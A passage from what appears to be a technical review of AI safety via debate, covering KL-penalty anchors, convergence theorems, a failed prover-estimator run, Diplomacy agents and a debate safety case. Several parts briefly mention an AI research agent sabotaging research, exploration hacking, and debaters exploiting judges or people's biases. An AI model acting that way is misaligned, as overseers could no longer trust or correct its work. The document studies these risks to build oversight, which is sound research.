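Training must also be able to reach the equilibrium. The clearest guarantee comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, uses two KL penalties at each update. One limits the distance from a fixed "magnet", which plays the role of the anchor, and the other limits the distance from the current strategy. The new strategy is proportional to

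[ π(x) τ(x)^(βη) exp( η q(x) ) ]^( 1 / (1 + βη) )

where π is the current strategy, τ the magnet, η the step size and q(x) the average reward of action x against the opponent's current strategy. A small step size keeps the new strategy close to the current one.

Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players update in this way, with η no larger than β/L², their distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ at every step. L is the size of the largest payoff, which is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If L is 1 and β is 0.1, the largest permitted step size is 0.1, and the distance is guaranteed to halve about every 70 steps. If β is 0.01, halving it can take about 6,900 steps. A penalty ten times lighter therefore makes the guaranteed progress about a hundred times slower, though actual progress may be faster than the guarantee.

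Without a penalty, the guarantee no longer holds. The simplest version of the algorithm becomes ordinary gradient training by both players, which can circle the equilibrium or move away from it. Irving and colleagues worried about such cycles in debate. A KL penalty directly remedies this by keeping each player's old strategies in use.

But the theorem covers any magnet that gives every action some probability, and Sokota and colleagues describe a uniform magnet as the standard case. Their results support using a penalty to stabilise training, but they give no reason to build the anchor from human argument.

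The guarantee applies to the final strategy, not just to an average over training. Many older methods converge only on average, so a developer would have to store the past models and switch between them. Munos and colleagues therefore designed Nash-MD, whose final strategy converges to the regularised equilibrium. The model trains against a mixture of its current and initial strategies, so the developer doesn't need to store past models. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Bakhtin and colleagues, contains a similar proof for two-player zero-sum games. That proof covers players with different penalty weights, as in the last row of the table, and players who see only samples of what the opponent does.

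These proofs apply to tabular strategies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every action in every situation. A language model uses the same weights for all its speeches, so an update that improves one speech changes others. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for tabular strategies. They also offer versions for neural networks based on the same principles, and they tested these on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, when a model's weights determine its strategy, less is known about training with a KL penalty than without one.

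*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists how its language-model version differs from its algorithm. The algorithm requires exact sums over all responses, which are impossible to compute when a response is a sequence of tokens. The language-model version uses one sampled comparison per prompt, so each update is noisy. It also clips (cuts off) extreme values of the drift estimate, which biases the penalty whenever the limit applies. A debater trained this way may settle somewhere other than the regularised equilibrium, or may not settle at all.

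*NashDreamer* reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet, or anchor, changes or its weight shrinks over time. R-NaD does have such results, but in debate this convergence removes the human influence. Consider the two-by-two game with the 50 per cent honest anchor and both weights at 0.1. If the designers reset the anchor each time training reaches equilibrium, abuse rises from 3 per cent to 7, 16, 35 and then 59 per cent over five stages. Each stage converges, but the sequence leads to the judge's equilibrium.

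### Equilibria that debaters fail to learn

Even if a good equilibrium exists, debaters may not be able to learn to play it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. They know which rules the judge might use but not which one the judge is using, and they learn only from one verdict per question.

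Lechner and colleagues show that in some of these games, debaters who compete can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate in testing the judge make only a constant number of mistakes. Competing debaters aren't trying to find out how the judge decides, so their debates may never produce the cases that would show it. This weakens the usual argument for debate, which assumes the players already know how the judge decides.

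Judging errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues describe games in which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to d × k. With d = 20 and 1 per cent of rounds misjudged, the debaters could therefore be wrong in about a fifth of rounds, give or take a constant factor. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct label in every uncorrupted round, the error rate can fall to about 1 per cent. These are worst cases, in which the errors occur where they do the most damage.

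A human anchor might help by giving the debaters a good initial idea of what persuades people, which would leave them fewer possible judges to tell apart. No theorem yet supports this.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a training run in which the models failed to learn. They tested prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one of these to examine further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. The questions came from QuALITY, and stronger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote.

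Both players began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chatbot with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration to give accurate probabilities. They trained the prover at every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty towards the base model. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover had at most about 20 rounds of updates.

During training, the prover's divergence from its base model stayed almost flat and its average reward was mostly negative, so Guan and Hou compare it to a static policy that sometimes wins by chance. This is less dramatic than the abstract's description of agents that degenerated into exploiting the estimator or making uninformative arguments. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters also produced rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter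 model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to one half.

This is poor evidence about human anchors because the anchor was an ordinary chatbot, the models were tiny by current standards, and the prover never drifted far enough for an anchor to restrain it. A heavy penalty could explain why the prover changed so little, but so could too few updates or a reward that had little to do with the quality of its arguments. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations.

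The run does show that a KL penalty can't give a model a skill the anchor lacks. If the anchor rarely breaks a claim into relevant parts and the reward is noisy, a model kept close to the anchor will stay bad at decomposing claims. Human demonstrations of good decompositions might have helped more than any choice of β. Guan and Hou suggest selecting a clean set of decompositions and training the estimator on them before the two players compete, then using stricter KL penalties when joint training resumes.

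### What human-anchored Diplomacy agents add

The best evidence that a human anchor can improve the outcome of self-play, and not only its stability, comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to win. In the version researchers use most, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty towards a model of human play to the search that chooses an agent's moves. At one penalty weight, the agent matched pure imitation at predicting human moves and scored 1.4 times as much. At a weight a hundred times smaller, it scored about 5 per cent higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty.

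Bakhtin and colleagues then used the penalty throughout self-play. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, their two agents averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points. Seven equal players would average about 14 per cent. An agent trained through self-play without human data averaged 13 per cent. Each agent played 50 games, so the agents' averages have standard errors of three or four percentage points.

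Their tests against a pool of other agents also help distinguish the effect of starting from human play from that of a continuing penalty for departing from it. The agent trained from scratch scored 13 per cent, one that started from human play but had no penalty scored 15 per cent, and the two penalised agents scored 28 and 29 per cent. The agent with only a human start drifted away from human play as training continued. The penalised agents also used a different search method, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference, but the results support the view that the effect of a human start can fade without a penalty.

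The reason for these gains doesn't fully apply to debate. Diplomacy has many workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them, so an agent trained by self-play can learn others and end up isolated when it plays with people. The rules still score every game correctly, so the anchor corrects the agent's expectations about the other players.

In a zero-sum debate, a debater doesn't need its opponent's cooperation, and an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. A human judge's verdict already reflects how hard an argument is for people to follow. As in the comparisons with StarCraft and Go, the weak point is the judge's score, so success in Diplomacy isn't evidence that human-like play corrects a judge's errors.

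The comparison is closer when a model judges the debates in training and people judge them later. Debaters could then learn conventions that only the model understands, and a human anchor might keep their arguments intelligible to people. The debaters would still need to avoid arguments that mislead both the model and people.

### The rock-paper-scissors objection

Human influence other than a penalty can also move an equilibrium. In Hubinger's combination of amplification and debate, a person with access to the model supplies some of the arguments. A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* objected that the case for debate depends on what happens at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and that people who aren't playing to win may change that equilibrium.

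The commenter's example is a model that advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The person is biased against paper and plays rock instead a third of the time when the model recommends it. If the model recommended each move equally often, the person would play too much rock. To make the person play each move equally often, the model should recommend paper 50 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and rock 17 per cent. The model learns to compensate for the person's bias, so its advice differs from the strategy it would play itself. In Hubinger's scheme, the model also learns to imitate the assisted person, which could conflict with this compensation.

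The commenter's possible answer was that an assisted person worth trusting should be more capable than the model alone. Hubinger said this was roughly his view. He mostly wanted training to end in amplification, so he wasn't very worried about losing the exact debate equilibrium. He also expected the model and the assisted person to become almost identical eventually. If the designers then phased out the imitation loss, the debate equilibrium should return.

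This answer is reasonable for a scheme that ends in imitation, but for one that ends in debate, it relies on the assisted person and the model becoming almost identical, which is part of what training has to achieve. If the two still differ, the model may learn to exploit or compensate for the person's habits.

A fixed KL penalty distorts the same game differently. Suppose people play rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a tie 0.5, and a penalty with weight 0.1 pulls both players towards this human pattern. At the regularised equilibrium, they play 35 per cent rock, 37 per cent paper and 28 per cent scissors. Paper is the most common move even though the anchor favours rock, because each player expects the other to play a little too much rock. A player who switched to always playing paper would gain only about 0.03. Designers can calculate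 a limit on this distortion from β and the anchor, but there is no such limit on the distortion from a person's mistakes in following advice.

### What a debate safety case needs from training

Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate training. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages that research.

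One main claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. The sketch divides this claim into three parts: models efficient enough to play such an equilibrium exist; training has settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes to either policy bring no improvement; and that local equilibrium is close to a global one.

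As evidence for the second part, Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from training, together with outputs that look roughly reasonable. They have little evidence for the third. They note that equilibria of certain tabular games are quick to compute, but debate isn't tabular, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would find the equilibrium in a realistic time. They also guess that exploration hacking is the main way training could get stuck, so they ask for exploration guarantees.

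An anchor could best support the claim that training has settled. A KL penalty discourages cycling, and in a finite tabular game it leaves only one equilibrium, so there are no local equilibria that aren't global. The theorems don't cover language models, whose shared weights can create such local equilibria. The penalty also doesn't rule out exploration hacking.

The safety case needs an approximate equilibrium of the debate game itself, so even at the regularised equilibrium, developers would have to account for the gap that the penalty creates. With β = 0.1 and a best reply that the anchor would make once in a hundred speeches, the bound allows a player to give up as much as 0.46 of a win. A lighter penalty narrows this gap but weakens the guarantee of convergence. Developers could estimate the actual gap by freezing one debater and training the other without a penalty. A large gain would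 need close inspection, since it could come from an honest strategy that the anchor had suppressed or from an exploit that it had prevented.

Buhl and colleagues treat the judge's reliability as a separate claim. They expect random errors to average out over training, so they ask for evidence that systematic errors are small, for example from trial debates on questions with known answers. Lechner and colleagues' results suggest caution about errors that are few but badly placed. An anchor can help only by keeping later debates close to the trial debates, which guarantees little unless the drift is tiny.
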